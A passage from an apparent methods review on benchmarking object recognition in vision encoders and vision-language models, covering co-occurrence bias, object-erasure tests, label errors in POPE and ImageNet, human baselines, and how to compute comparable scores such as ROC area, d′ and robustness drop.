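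These tests make it very unlikely that most of the drop comes from objects that are badly drawn or missing. They can't rule out texture differences that affect a neural network but that people ignore. Gairola and colleagues also redrew some scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With three companions, Co-DINO's gap was 10.6 points on the redrawn scenes and 7.6 on the originals. But the two generators are closely related, so an unrelated one would have been a better check.

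### Larger encoders and more training data

Larger encoders had smaller gaps on STRANGE-Bench. The gap fell from 28.1 points for the smallest DINOv3 encoder tested to 19.8 for the largest, and the score on companions that never appear together in COCO rose from 19.0% to 52.8%. OpenCLIP's gap fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points, with little improvement beyond the second-largest size.

The gap was larger for encoders trained on more data. Among encoders of similar size, it was 10.8 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion. It also rose from 19.3 for the first DINO to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. Larger datasets were therefore not enough to remove the gap, but these comparisons do not show that the extra data widened it, because each DINO generation also changed the training method.

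### What retraining changed

Gairola and colleagues tried to weaken the associations by pasting cut-out objects into training photographs. X-Paste, an existing method, picks the classes to paste without regard to what is already in the photograph. Their own method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, favours unusual combinations. It takes the largest object a in the photograph and picks class j with a probability proportional to

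exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

A class with an NPMI of −0.3 is about 2.4 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.2, and a class that never appears with the largest object is about eight times as likely. The new method applies only to the last part of training, which also adds 7,805 generated scenes with unusual combinations. The final model averages the resulting weights with those of a model that finished training with ordinary pasting.

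For the DINOv3 classifier, this reduced the average gap on STRANGE-Bench from 22.2 points to −0.8, and on COCO photographs from 5.5 to 3.9. Overall F1 on COCO rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.5%. But X-Paste alone reduced the two gaps to −0.7 and 4.1, so almost all of the improvement came from simply pasting objects. Averaged over four training runs each, the gap on COCO was 4.1 for the new method and 4.2 for X-Paste.

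The improvement also mostly failed to transfer to other photographs. On Objects365, with groups based on that collection's own NPMI, the classifier's gap was 7.9 points with standard training and 7.7 with the new method. Combining the new method with X-Paste reduced Co-DINO's gap from 6.3 to 1.0 on STRANGE-Bench, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 on COCO photographs. Either the training teaches something specific to pasted and generated pictures, or much of the gap in photographs comes from differences such as size and occlusion that pasting doesn't address. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

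Erasing accompanying objects from the training photographs worked less well than adding unusual ones. Gairola and colleagues took photographs with two classes of object, erased one class and trained the DINOv3 classifier to recognise the other. The gap on STRANGE-Bench fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the gap on COCO rose from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that a model has to be trained on objects alongside a variety of other objects, because training on objects alone doesn't prepare it for unusual combinations.

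The most useful result for judging encoders comes from training only the linear probe and leaving DINOv3 frozen. With X-Paste and sampling that favoured unusual pairs, the probe's gap on STRANGE-Bench fell from 23.9 to 6.0 points, and its score on unusual scenes rose from 39.6% to 68.1%. About three quarters of the gap disappeared without changing the encoder's vectors. Gairola and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to associations within the frozen features. That is plausible, but most of the original gap seems to have come from how the probe learned to use those features.

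### The same scene without the object

Researchers can change the objects around a target to test whether a model still detects it. They can also erase the target and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged to test whether the scene causes false positives.

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked whether models "still see removed objects". Their benchmark, ROHE, is one of several that remove objects to test for errors caused by co-occurrence, according to the comparison in *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

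For ReactBench's own removal task, Relational Erasure, Zhou and colleagues looked for common relations between objects in Visual Genome, such as wheels under a skateboard, and used an image editor to erase one of the two objects. People checked the pictures and questions. The task has 1,595 edited pictures, with 12 questions each.

The best of the 13 open models, Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, was right on 64.5% of the questions. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored only 48.0%. But the wording of the question had a large effect on the average accuracy:

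| Wording | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of what is normal | "Skateboards typically have four wheels", then a request to describe what is there | 69.3% |
| Direct | Are there four wheels beneath the skateboard? | 57.8% |
| Assumes the object is there | What are the wheels made of? | 55.6% |
| Absurd alternative | Are there wheels or chicken wings? | 31.6% |

The models did best with the reminder, which was meant to mislead them. Perhaps it helped by signalling that the question could be a trick. The low score with the absurd alternative is weak evidence of a visual error, since the question offers two wrong answers and the model has to reject both. The pictures are the same for every wording, so the 38-point range must come from how the models handle the question.

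Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to classify the errors by the reasoning the models wrote out. It attributed 34.8% to associations with the scene, 33.2% to associations with an activity, and 26.9% to filling in missing parts of an object. The written reasoning may not reflect what caused the errors.

The results cover only edited pictures, so they do not show whether a model could recognise the wheels before their removal. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both the original and the edited copy of 452 pictures, asking the same question about each. Each edit removed one essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. The possible answers were "clearly visible", "visible but hard to see" and "not visible". The table shows four of the nine models, all released in 2026, and three human annotators.

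| | Correct on originals | Correct on edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% |

All nine models missed the removal in 73 of the pairs. The human score is somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues re-edited any picture that at least two of the three annotators got wrong, but the difference is far too large for this to explain. The high scores on the originals mean little by themselves, since a model could get them all right by assuming that every bicycle has a handlebar.

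These tests evaluate whole vision-language models, but Awal and colleagues report results for encoders alone on their pairs of pictures that differ in one object, such as the dog and the doll on the couch. An encoder passes a pair if each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other, and each picture scores higher with its own caption. Guessing would pass 16.7% of the pairs. CLIP ViT-L/14 passed 78.1%, the larger SigLIP encoder 84.5%, and people 83.1%.

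So these encoders can often detect a change of object in an otherwise identical scene. This is easier than detecting a removal, though, because the doll is evidence that the picture doesn't show a dog, whereas an erased mouse leaves only empty desk. Awal and colleagues also used a LLaVA model to discard edited pictures that it classified as not matching their captions. LLaVA models use CLIP's encoder, so this step may have removed pictures that CLIP would have got wrong.

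### Traces of the editing

A photograph with an object erased differs from one taken without the object. ReactBench asks what is beneath a wheelless skateboard and accepts "a slight shadow" as an answer. A shadow is evidence of an object, so a model that reports wheels there isn't relying only on its expectations.

Editing can also make the task easier by leaving traces that reveal which pictures have something missing. In MissingBench-Verified, annotators rated visible traces of editing at 2.8 out of 5 on edited copies and 1.4 on originals. An image generator made 64% of the edits, and its output often had a different resolution from the original. In one case, a 450-pixel original became a 1,024-pixel copy. Saving all the pictures in the same format does not remove such differences.

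Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model to separate originals from edited copies. Given one of each, the probe would rank them correctly about 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the model's own immediate answer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the probe detected the missing handlebar or only the smoothed patch where it used to be.

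A better control would put traces of editing in both pictures. For the desk, a test builder could erase the mouse from one copy and a coffee cup of similar size from the other, leaving the mouse in place. If a probe detects only the editing, it cannot tell the two pictures apart. Masking the object, as POPEv2 does, avoids invented background but leaves an obvious patch.

### What CLIP scores when only the background is left

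Removal tests show that a scene can lead to a false positive, but not how much the scene contributes to an encoder's score. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, divide CLIP's score for a name into four terms:

score = object + context + interaction + remainder

The context term is what the background contributes by itself. The interaction term is the extra contribution when a particular object and background appear together. Peng and colleagues argue that CLIP's training strengthens both terms for objects and backgrounds that often appear together, because the background helps match a picture with its caption.

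They found that the context term remains when a picture contains only the background. For example, a picture of the sea with no bird in it can get a raised score for "albatross". Evidence of this effect would be a higher score for "mouse" on an empty desk than on other backgrounds without a mouse. A score above zero is not enough, because almost any picture and text have some similarity.

Combining the two designs gives that comparison. Suppose CLIP's scores for "mouse" are as follows:

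| | Mouse present | Mouse erased |
|---|---|---|
| Desk with keyboard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Bathroom shelf | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Adding the mouse raises the score by 0.04 on both the shelf and the desk, so the object and scene do not interact, and the encoder registers the mouse equally well in both places. Moving from the shelf to the desk raises the score by 0.05. Because this effect is larger, the desk without a mouse scores higher than the shelf with one, and no single threshold can classify all four pictures correctly. Subtracting each scene's score without the mouse leaves 0.04 when the mouse is present and 0 when it is absent.

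Peng and colleagues do something similar without editing the picture. They estimate which patch tokens belong to the background, combine them into a background vector, and subtract its score from the whole picture's score. They report that this improves CLIP's accuracy on objects in unusual surroundings without retraining. However, the method identifies the background by CLIP's own scores for each patch, and self-attention can carry information about the mouse into the tokens around it. We can therefore be less sure that the background vector excludes the mouse than if it came from a photograph of an empty desk.

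### When it is reasonable to rely on context

One objection to all of these tests is that context is useful evidence. If 65% of desks with a keyboard also have a mouse, a model should need less visual evidence to report a mouse there than on a beach. Gairola and colleagues accept that context is informative and criticize only relying on it too much.

Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

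The strength of the evidence is how many times as likely the visible details would be with a mouse as without one. A probability of 0.65 corresponds to odds of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. If the details favour absence by five to one, the odds fall to 1.86/5 = 0.37, a probability of 0.27, so the answer should be no. If they favour absence only slightly, with a strength of 0.6, the odds fall to 1.86 × 0.6 = 1.11, a probability of 0.53, so the best guess is still yes.

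This happens whenever the strength is between 0.54 and 1. If the photographs come from ordinary desks and both kinds of error are equally bad, answering yes in these cases produces the most correct answers. On a test made only of desks without a mouse, all of those answers would be false positives. A high false positive rate on hard negatives therefore doesn't prove that a model is badly designed.

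It is still an error in several situations, the first being when the 65% does not apply to the photographs. If a test contains equal numbers of keyboard desks with and without a mouse, the same evidence gives a probability of 37.5%, and the better answer is no. A model trained on COCO or the web may have a similar problem with any user whose desks differ from those in its training data.

How sure a model should be before it answers yes also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Someone who asks whether a saw still has its guard already knows that saws usually have one, and needs to know about this saw. If a false yes is ten times as harmful as a false no, the model should answer yes only when the probability that the guard is there is above 10/11, or about 91%. Luo and colleagues designed their benchmark for inspections of this kind.

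A system can also count the same context twice. An encoder's output may already reflect that mice often accompany keyboards, and the language model may then apply the same expectation. The starting odds become 1.86² ≈ 3.45, so the system will answer yes even when the visual evidence favours absence by three to one.

Finally, relying on context is hard to defend when the visual evidence is clear. People recognised 97.3% of the main objects in STRANGE-Bench's strangest scenes, while the DINOv3 classifier missed a third of them. Its behaviour could be consistent with Bayes' rule if its training had made it treat combinations absent from COCO as nearly impossible. If an object's prior probability is one in 100,000, even evidence favouring it by 1,000 to one raises that probability to only 1%. Such a strong expectation should at least improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the retraining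 results suggest that it did not. After training with pasted objects, the fine-tuned classifier did better on unusual scenes and slightly better on typical COCO photographs (80.6%, up from 79.8%). With the frozen encoder, however, the linear probe's score on typical photographs fell slightly, from 71.8% to 70.1%.

A tester can check whether an encoder registers an object by comparing the same scene with and without it, because the prior odds are the same for both pictures. Suppose the visual evidence for a mouse has a strength of 5 on the original desk and 0.6 after the mouse is removed. A model that combines this evidence correctly with the prior will give probabilities of 90% and 53%, and answer yes both times. The second answer is wrong, but the ratio of the odds is 5/0.6 = 8.3 whatever the prior, so the model has registered the difference. If it gave 90% for both pictures, the comparison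 would give no sign that it had registered the mouse.

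## Checking labels on the selected images

A mislabeled image can look like a difficult one in the test results. If an annotator labels a photograph "mouse" when the desk in it has only a black stone on it, any good encoder will give "mouse" a low score, and a filter for hard positives will select the photograph. Selecting for difficulty therefore raises the share of wrong labels among the selected images, even when most labels in the full collection are right.

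### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose 2% of 10,000 positive labels are wrong, and a filter keeps 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It keeps 120 of the 200 wrong labels and 490 of the 9,800 right ones, so 120 of the 610 selected pairs, or about 20%, are wrong. In general,

share wrong after selection = share wrong before × (share of wrong labels kept / share of all labels kept)

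which here gives 0.02 × 0.60/0.061 = 0.197.

Hard negatives are more likely to be mislabeled even when no model selects them, because an object that the scene suggests is more likely to be present but overlooked. In the invented collection, 65% of images with a keyboard contain a mouse, compared with only 1.8% of all images. If annotators overlook 2% of mice, whether or not the image has a keyboard, 1,000 keyboard images include 13 with an overlooked mouse and 350 with no mouse, so 3.6% of the "no mouse" labels are wrong. In 1,000 random images, only 0.04% of those labels are wrong.

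In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how concentrated wrong labels are among the ImageNet validation photographs that image classifiers get wrong. Each of the 50,000 validation photographs has one label from 1,000 classes. Guo could count the wrong labels because two teams had already relabelled the photographs.

| Photographs kept | Share of the set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
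| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the number of remaining photographs halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Many of the correctly labelled photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong showed several objects, so the classifiers may have named an object other than the labelled one. Only 11% of the photographs in the last row had a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier named.

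The exact rates depend on which relabelling is treated as correct. Under the second, 15.7% of labels are wrong overall and 69% in the last row, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of photographs. ImageNet also has many similar classes, which makes its rates a poor guide to presence questions, though the effect should be in the same direction.

Some difficulty remains after cleaning. Guo took the photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models had an accuracy of 22% on the whole set and 44% on the 444 photographs that were confirmed in both relabellings to show only the labelled class.

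### Errors in POPE

Neuhaus and Hein checked the COCO labels behind POPE's questions. Two people looked at all 500 photographs and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each object in the questions. The table shows the results in percent.

| POPE's label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random sampling | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent, popular sampling | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
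| Absent, adversarial sampling | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

The wrong "present" labels mostly came from similar or related objects, such as parsley labelled as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The wrong "absent" labels mostly came from objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw, so these images were hard positives wrongly included among the negatives.

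The low error rate with random sampling fits the keyboard example. However, adversarial sampling produced more ambiguous cases than popular sampling but no more outright errors.

A smaller audit also found that labels were wrong more often for present objects than for absent ones. In a sample from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of questions with false assumptions, the error rates were 4.7% for present objects and 0.9% for absent objects.

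POPE did not select the objects it labels as present for difficulty, so 9.3% is roughly the label error rate before any filtering. If the hypothetical filter started from that rate instead of 2%, 55% of the labels in the resulting set would be wrong.

The published results also show directly that label errors are concentrated among a model's misses. InternVL2.5-26B answered "no" for 98 of the 1,500 objects labelled present. With the corrected labels and random sampling, it missed only nine, so at least 89 of the original 98 misses were on wrong or ambiguous labels. Anyone who collected those 98 as hard positives would have had at most nine usable examples.

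### How the corrections changed the ranking

Neuhaus and Hein made the corrected benchmark, RePOPE, by reversing the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous questions. They then ranked 17 models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of yes answers that are correct). The table shows averages over the three kinds of sampling.

| Model | F1, POPE | Rank | F1, RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
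| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 89.3% | 7 | 89.8% | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

The original labels rewarded models that answered "yes" too readily. Since 9.3% of the objects labelled present were not there, a model that answered every question correctly would have had a recall of at most 90.7%. InternVL2.5-26B had 93.5%, so it must have answered "yes" for at least about 40 absent objects, and POPE counted those answers as correct. The recall of PaliGemma2-3B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from 79.7% to 90.1% when the labels changed.

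The first ten models on POPE also originally scored within 1.3 points of one another, so small corrections could reorder them. Correcting labels had less effect on the rankings when Guo rescored part of another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, where the top ten models moved by at most two places.

Some later work uses the corrected labels, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), which applies them to the COCO part of POPE. POPE scores need to be reported with the labels used, because the choice of labels alone changes PaliGemma2-3B's score by 5.5 points.

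### Few wrong labels can explain many false positives

A label error rate of 2.2% among the adversarial negatives amounts to 33 of 1,500 questions. PaliGemma2-3B had only 64 false positives on those 1,500 questions. If it answered "yes" to all 33 mislabeled ones, about half of its false positives were correct answers, and its actual false positive rate was about 2.1% instead of 4.3%. The roughly 110 ambiguous questions could account for some of the remaining false positives.

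Relabelling reduced PaliGemma2-3B's false positives under adversarial sampling only from 64 to 57, because the corrections added new false positives as well as removing old ones. The new ones came from objects wrongly labelled present for which the model had answered "yes". With random sampling, false positives rose from 10 to 29, so the corrections must have added between 19 and 29. The adversarial count of 57 includes these same additions, so only 28 to 38 of the original 64 remain.

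Augustin and colleagues checked the labels behind the older PaliGemma's 137 false positives across POPE's three kinds of sampling. The object was visible in 35 of the photographs and another 31 were ambiguous, so nearly half of the apparent errors were not clear mistakes. This share will tend to grow as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

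### What COCO-ReM repaired

COCO-ReM, the corrected version of COCO's labels that MIOH uses, fixes some of these problems better than others. According to Singh and colleagues, many of the objects it added belong to groups, such as bananas in a basket, books on a shelf or chairs in a stadium. Labeling another book on a shelf changes the answer to a counting question, but not to "Is there a book?" So although COCO-ReM added 3,908 objects to the validation set, it changed fewer presence labels than that.

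Some of the remaining gaps come from LVIS, the source of most of the added objects. For each photograph, LVIS lists classes whose objects it labels, classes that annotators confirmed as absent, and classes that nobody checked. Singh and colleagues used detectors to search for objects of the unchecked classes, but only in the validation set.

COCO-ReM also did little to correct wrongly named objects, the main problem that Neuhaus and Hein found among POPE's positives. Singh and colleagues looked for naming errors in 410 pairs of nearly identical masks, where one object usually had two different labels. This check would have missed an object with only a wrong label, such as parsley labelled as broccoli.

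Removing these duplicates makes sense for testing detectors, but it can create a bad hard negative. Once an armchair has only the label "chair", the photograph may seem to contain no couch. A model that sees the armchair and answers "yes" when asked about a couch then gets a false positive because of how "couch" is defined. There does not seem to be a published estimate of how many wrong presence labels remain in COCO-ReM.

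### Detectors and language models as judges

Using an object detector to decide which objects are absent from an image saves a lot of work, but detectors tend to miss the same small objects as the encoders under test. A photograph of a forest trail with a tiny mountain bike in the distance may then be mislabeled as a hard negative for "mountain bike", and an encoder that detects the bike will lose a point.

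DASH relied on a detector to rule objects out, but Augustin and colleagues found that some of the selected images did contain the object. Some showed mountain bikes that were very small and difficult to spot. The detector also missed pots and taps in plain view, and it did not count vans as cars or plush mice as mice. Most of the errors came from a few classes, so a class can be unusable even when the average error rate is low.

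Even so, DASH's label error rate of 5.2% is well below the 25.5% among PaliGemma's false positives on POPE, where human annotators had decided which objects were absent. This may be partly because DASH searched for scenes without the object, so fewer of its images contained it.

Newer detectors are more accurate but still fall short of people. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) measured how well their detector judged whether an object was in an image. They used a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance. The detector scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. Adding language models trained to check its output raised the score to 0.87. These scores are averages over all the objects, so the gap may be wider for tiny ones.

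General vision-language models can also fail as judges on one set of images even if they work well on another. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On difficult ImageNet photographs, the two models together found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels both rejected were wrong. On a sample from ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified.

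It is safer to use detectors and language models to select candidate photographs for people to check, as Singh and colleagues did for COCO-ReM's validation set.

### A procedure for checking

The first step is to define each class in writing, with example pictures. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether an airport vehicle is a car. "Mouse" also needs a definition, since it can mean an animal or a device, and annotators have to know whether to count a trackball or a mouse shown on a monitor. The question should use the same definition, for example by asking about a "computer mouse".

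Annotators should then check every photograph for every class in the test, including classes that the existing labels list as absent. Carion and colleagues separate the task of judging whether each marked object is correct from that of judging whether any object of the class is still unmarked. Only the second task can establish that a class is absent. Checking ten classes in 1,000 photographs takes 10,000 judgements per annotator.

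At least two people, and preferably three, should check each photograph independently. They should see it at full resolution, be able to zoom in, and not know the original label or any model's answer. A majority vote, which Min and colleagues used for MIOH, is a poor way to decide whether a hidden object is there. If each of three annotators has a 20% chance of missing a half-covered mouse, and their misses are independent, at least two will miss it 10.4% of the time, but all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. A single "yes" should therefore be enough to send the photograph back for a second look, with the supposed object marked. The gain will be smaller in practice because people tend to miss the same objects.

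Cases that remain unclear should be labelled "ambiguous" and left out of the main score. The builder should publish the number of ambiguous cases in each group, because selecting for difficulty is likely to select ambiguous images too. Among the 200 difficult images from ImageNet-A that Guo's annotator labelled, 60 were unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had wrong labels, but the rate for all 200 could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the unclear images were also mislabelled.

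The easy controls, and the questions that models got right, need the same checks as the errors. *ImageNet-Hard* shows why. When Guo accepted additional correct answers but kept the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. But the model had been getting credit for naming objects that were not there. When Guo also removed the original answers that were wrong, and left out photographs with no ImageNet class, the gain was only 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

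Reviewing only the labels that differ from current models' predictions also misses errors that could be found with later models. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that five reviewers examined a strong model's remaining mistakes on ImageNet. In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had reviewed that answer. The reviewers decided that the model was right, or the label wrong, in 140 of these cases.

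### Human baselines

Annotators can establish whether an object is present if they can zoom in and take their time. Measuring how hard the object is to find requires a separate group of people working under fixed conditions.

Most benchmarks provide little information about human scores or the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports on 101 visual question-answering benchmarks and found that 52 had no human score. Of the other 49, only one gave a time limit and only one gave the display resolution.

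They then tested 153 people on 960 questions, most with two possible answers, from ten benchmarks. Participants scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people did in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

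Display size matters especially for small objects. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants in this study reached at most 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They saw images no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so they may have been unable to make out some of the details. The two scores also come from different sets of questions and answer formats.

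Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit. For small and hidden objects, though, a generous limit, such as ten seconds, would be useful, because without one the score depends on how patiently people search. Participants should be able to zoom in, and half of the photographs should not contain the object. If the annotators confirmed a mouse but only 60% of participants found it in ten seconds, the photograph is a valid hard positive. If nearly all participants found it and most encoders missed it, the difficulty is specific to the encoders. If the annotators could not agree that the mouse was there, the photograph should be left out of the test, even if many models get it wrong.

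## Computing scores that can be compared

Even with correct labels, a badly chosen score can rank the wrong model first. A model that always answers yes is right on 100% of the hard positives and 0% of the hard negatives, so test results should include both accuracies side by side for every model.

### Four ways to summarise the same answers

Suppose an encoder scores the text "a computer mouse" against 100 photographs of half-covered mice and 100 photographs of desks without one. This table shows invented results at three thresholds, with a model that always outputs "yes" for comparison. All columns except the last are in percent.

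| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.50 |
| Low threshold | 88 | 55 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 0.77 |
| Middle threshold | 70 | 30 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 0.77 |
| High threshold | 45 | 12 | 66.5 | 57.3 | 28.5 | 0.77 |

The low and high thresholds give the same accuracy, although the encoder misses 12 mice with the low threshold and 55 with the high one. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so models that answer yes often tend to get higher scores. Here the low threshold has the highest F1, and the model that always answers yes scores higher than the encoder with the high threshold.

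The yes-rate is the share of all questions that get a yes. It measures a tendency, not quality, but it becomes useful together with accuracy. If half the photographs contain the object, then in percentage points

recall = accuracy + yes-rate − 50

false positive rate = 50 + yes-rate − accuracy

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random photograph with a mouse scores higher than a random one without. The area is the best of the four measures for comparing encoders, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It should be calculated for each class and then averaged, since an encoder may give "person" higher scores than "fork" in every photograph. However, users can't tell from it how many errors to expect at the threshold they choose.

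Published F1 scores can also be misleading. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested models on POPEv2, which has 500 COCO photographs and 500 copies with one object blacked out. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a slightly higher F1 than InternVL2-8B (77.4% against 76.9%), but its accuracy was lower, and it wrongly answered yes for 51.0% of the blacked-out objects, compared with 35.8% for InternVL2-8B.

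Some models return only a yes or a no, which gives a single point on the ROC curve. *Signal detection theory* can separate ability from a preference for yes even then. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to questions about whether two pictures show the same animal, with these formulas:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

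The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so z(70%) is 0.52. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of picture better, and a negative c means it is biased toward yes. In the invented table, d′ is 1.05 at all three thresholds, while c goes from −0.65 to 0 to 0.65. The function z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions. The method assumes that the underlying scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, which a tester can't check from yes-or-no answers at a single threshold.

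Recent models can still strongly favour one answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. The models' values of c ranged from −1.10 to 1.45, while people's stayed close to zero.

### Fixing the threshold on separate data

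Different encoders produce scores on different scales, so using one threshold for all of them, such as 0.25, would favour some over others. Choosing the best threshold for each encoder on the test photographs is no better, because the threshold will partly fit chance features of those photographs.

The solution is to set each encoder's threshold on a separate calibration set, for example 200 photographs with a mouse and 200 without, taken from the same source as the test photographs but not overlapping with them. The tester chooses every threshold by the same rule, such as a false positive rate of 10% on the calibration set, and keeps it fixed for the test. With 200 mouse-free photographs, that 10% has a margin of error of about four points, so the tester should also report the false positive rate on the test photographs.

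Easy and hard cases must use the same threshold. If covering half of a mouse lowers every score by 0.03, a separate threshold for covered mice would hide the effect. A user also could not apply that threshold without knowing in advance that the mouse was covered.

For a vision-language model, the wording of the question can act like a threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this effect in language models judging texts, where changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average but d′ by only 0.16. A yes-rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and testers should choose the prompt, like the threshold, on separate data.

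### The robustness drop

The robustness drop measures how much a model loses on hard cases:

robustness drop = score on matched controls − score on hard cases

The score for hard positives is recall, and the score for hard negatives is the share of correct "no" answers. If a model finds 90% of fully visible mice and 70% of half-covered mice with the same visible area, recall drops by 20 percentage points.

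The control and the hard case must have the same correct answer. Otherwise the drop may measure only a preference for yes, as the questions in *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The benchmark has 300 pairs of generated pictures, such as a chicken with two wings and a chicken with six. Both pictures get the same question, for example whether the chicken has two wings and not six. In the published examples, the answer is yes for the ordinary picture and no for the strange one. If that is true throughout, then

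drop = share of yes on ordinary pictures − share of no on strange pictures = 2 × yes-rate − 100%

A model that guessed at random would have no drop, and one that always answered yes would have a drop of 100 points. A model that ignored the pictures and answered yes to about 65% of the questions would have about the same drop as GPT-5.4, 29.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the strange pictures than on the ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues warn that a tendency to answer no would shrink a model's drop.

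Their multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but on them the relative drop, which is the drop divided by the score on the controls, can rank models differently from the absolute drop. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the last column of the table divides the drop by the control score minus 25 percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Strange pictures | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Relative to score above guessing |
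|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B Instruct | 74.0% | 32.0% | 42.0 points | 56.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 93.7% | 42.0% | 51.7 points | 55.2% | 75.2% |

The larger model is better on both kinds of picture, but its absolute drop is almost ten points bigger. The smaller model had less room to drop because it started only 49 points above guessing. This is a floor effect, which Min and colleagues also suggested as the reason for MIOH's flat counting scores. The ordinary relative drops are too close to separate the models with 300 pairs. Correcting for guessing shows the smaller model's weakness more clearly, although scores can fall below the 25% guessing rate here, because one of the wrong options is the answer that common sense suggests.

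Recall near 100% also distorts the drop. Suppose that covering part of a mouse lowers the score each of two encoders gives it by half a standard deviation. If these scores are normally distributed, an encoder with 99% recall on the controls falls to 96.6%, while one with 70% falls to 51.0%. The same loss of evidence therefore produces drops of 2.4 and 19 points. It is best to publish both recall figures along with the drop, and to compare drops only between models that do about equally well on the controls.

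### Scoring pictures in pairs

Paired scoring gives credit only if a model answers yes for the photograph with the mouse and no for the matching one without it. A model that always answers yes scores zero, and one that answers by coin flip scores 25% on average. With a recall of r and a false positive rate of f, the paired score can be anywhere from r − f (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of r and 1 − f, depending on how often the two kinds of error fall on the same pairs.

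In *Seeing without Looking*, for example, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions about objects that were present, then blacked out the object or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often three models answered yes.

| Model | Original | Object's pixels blacked out | Object's whole box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
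| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

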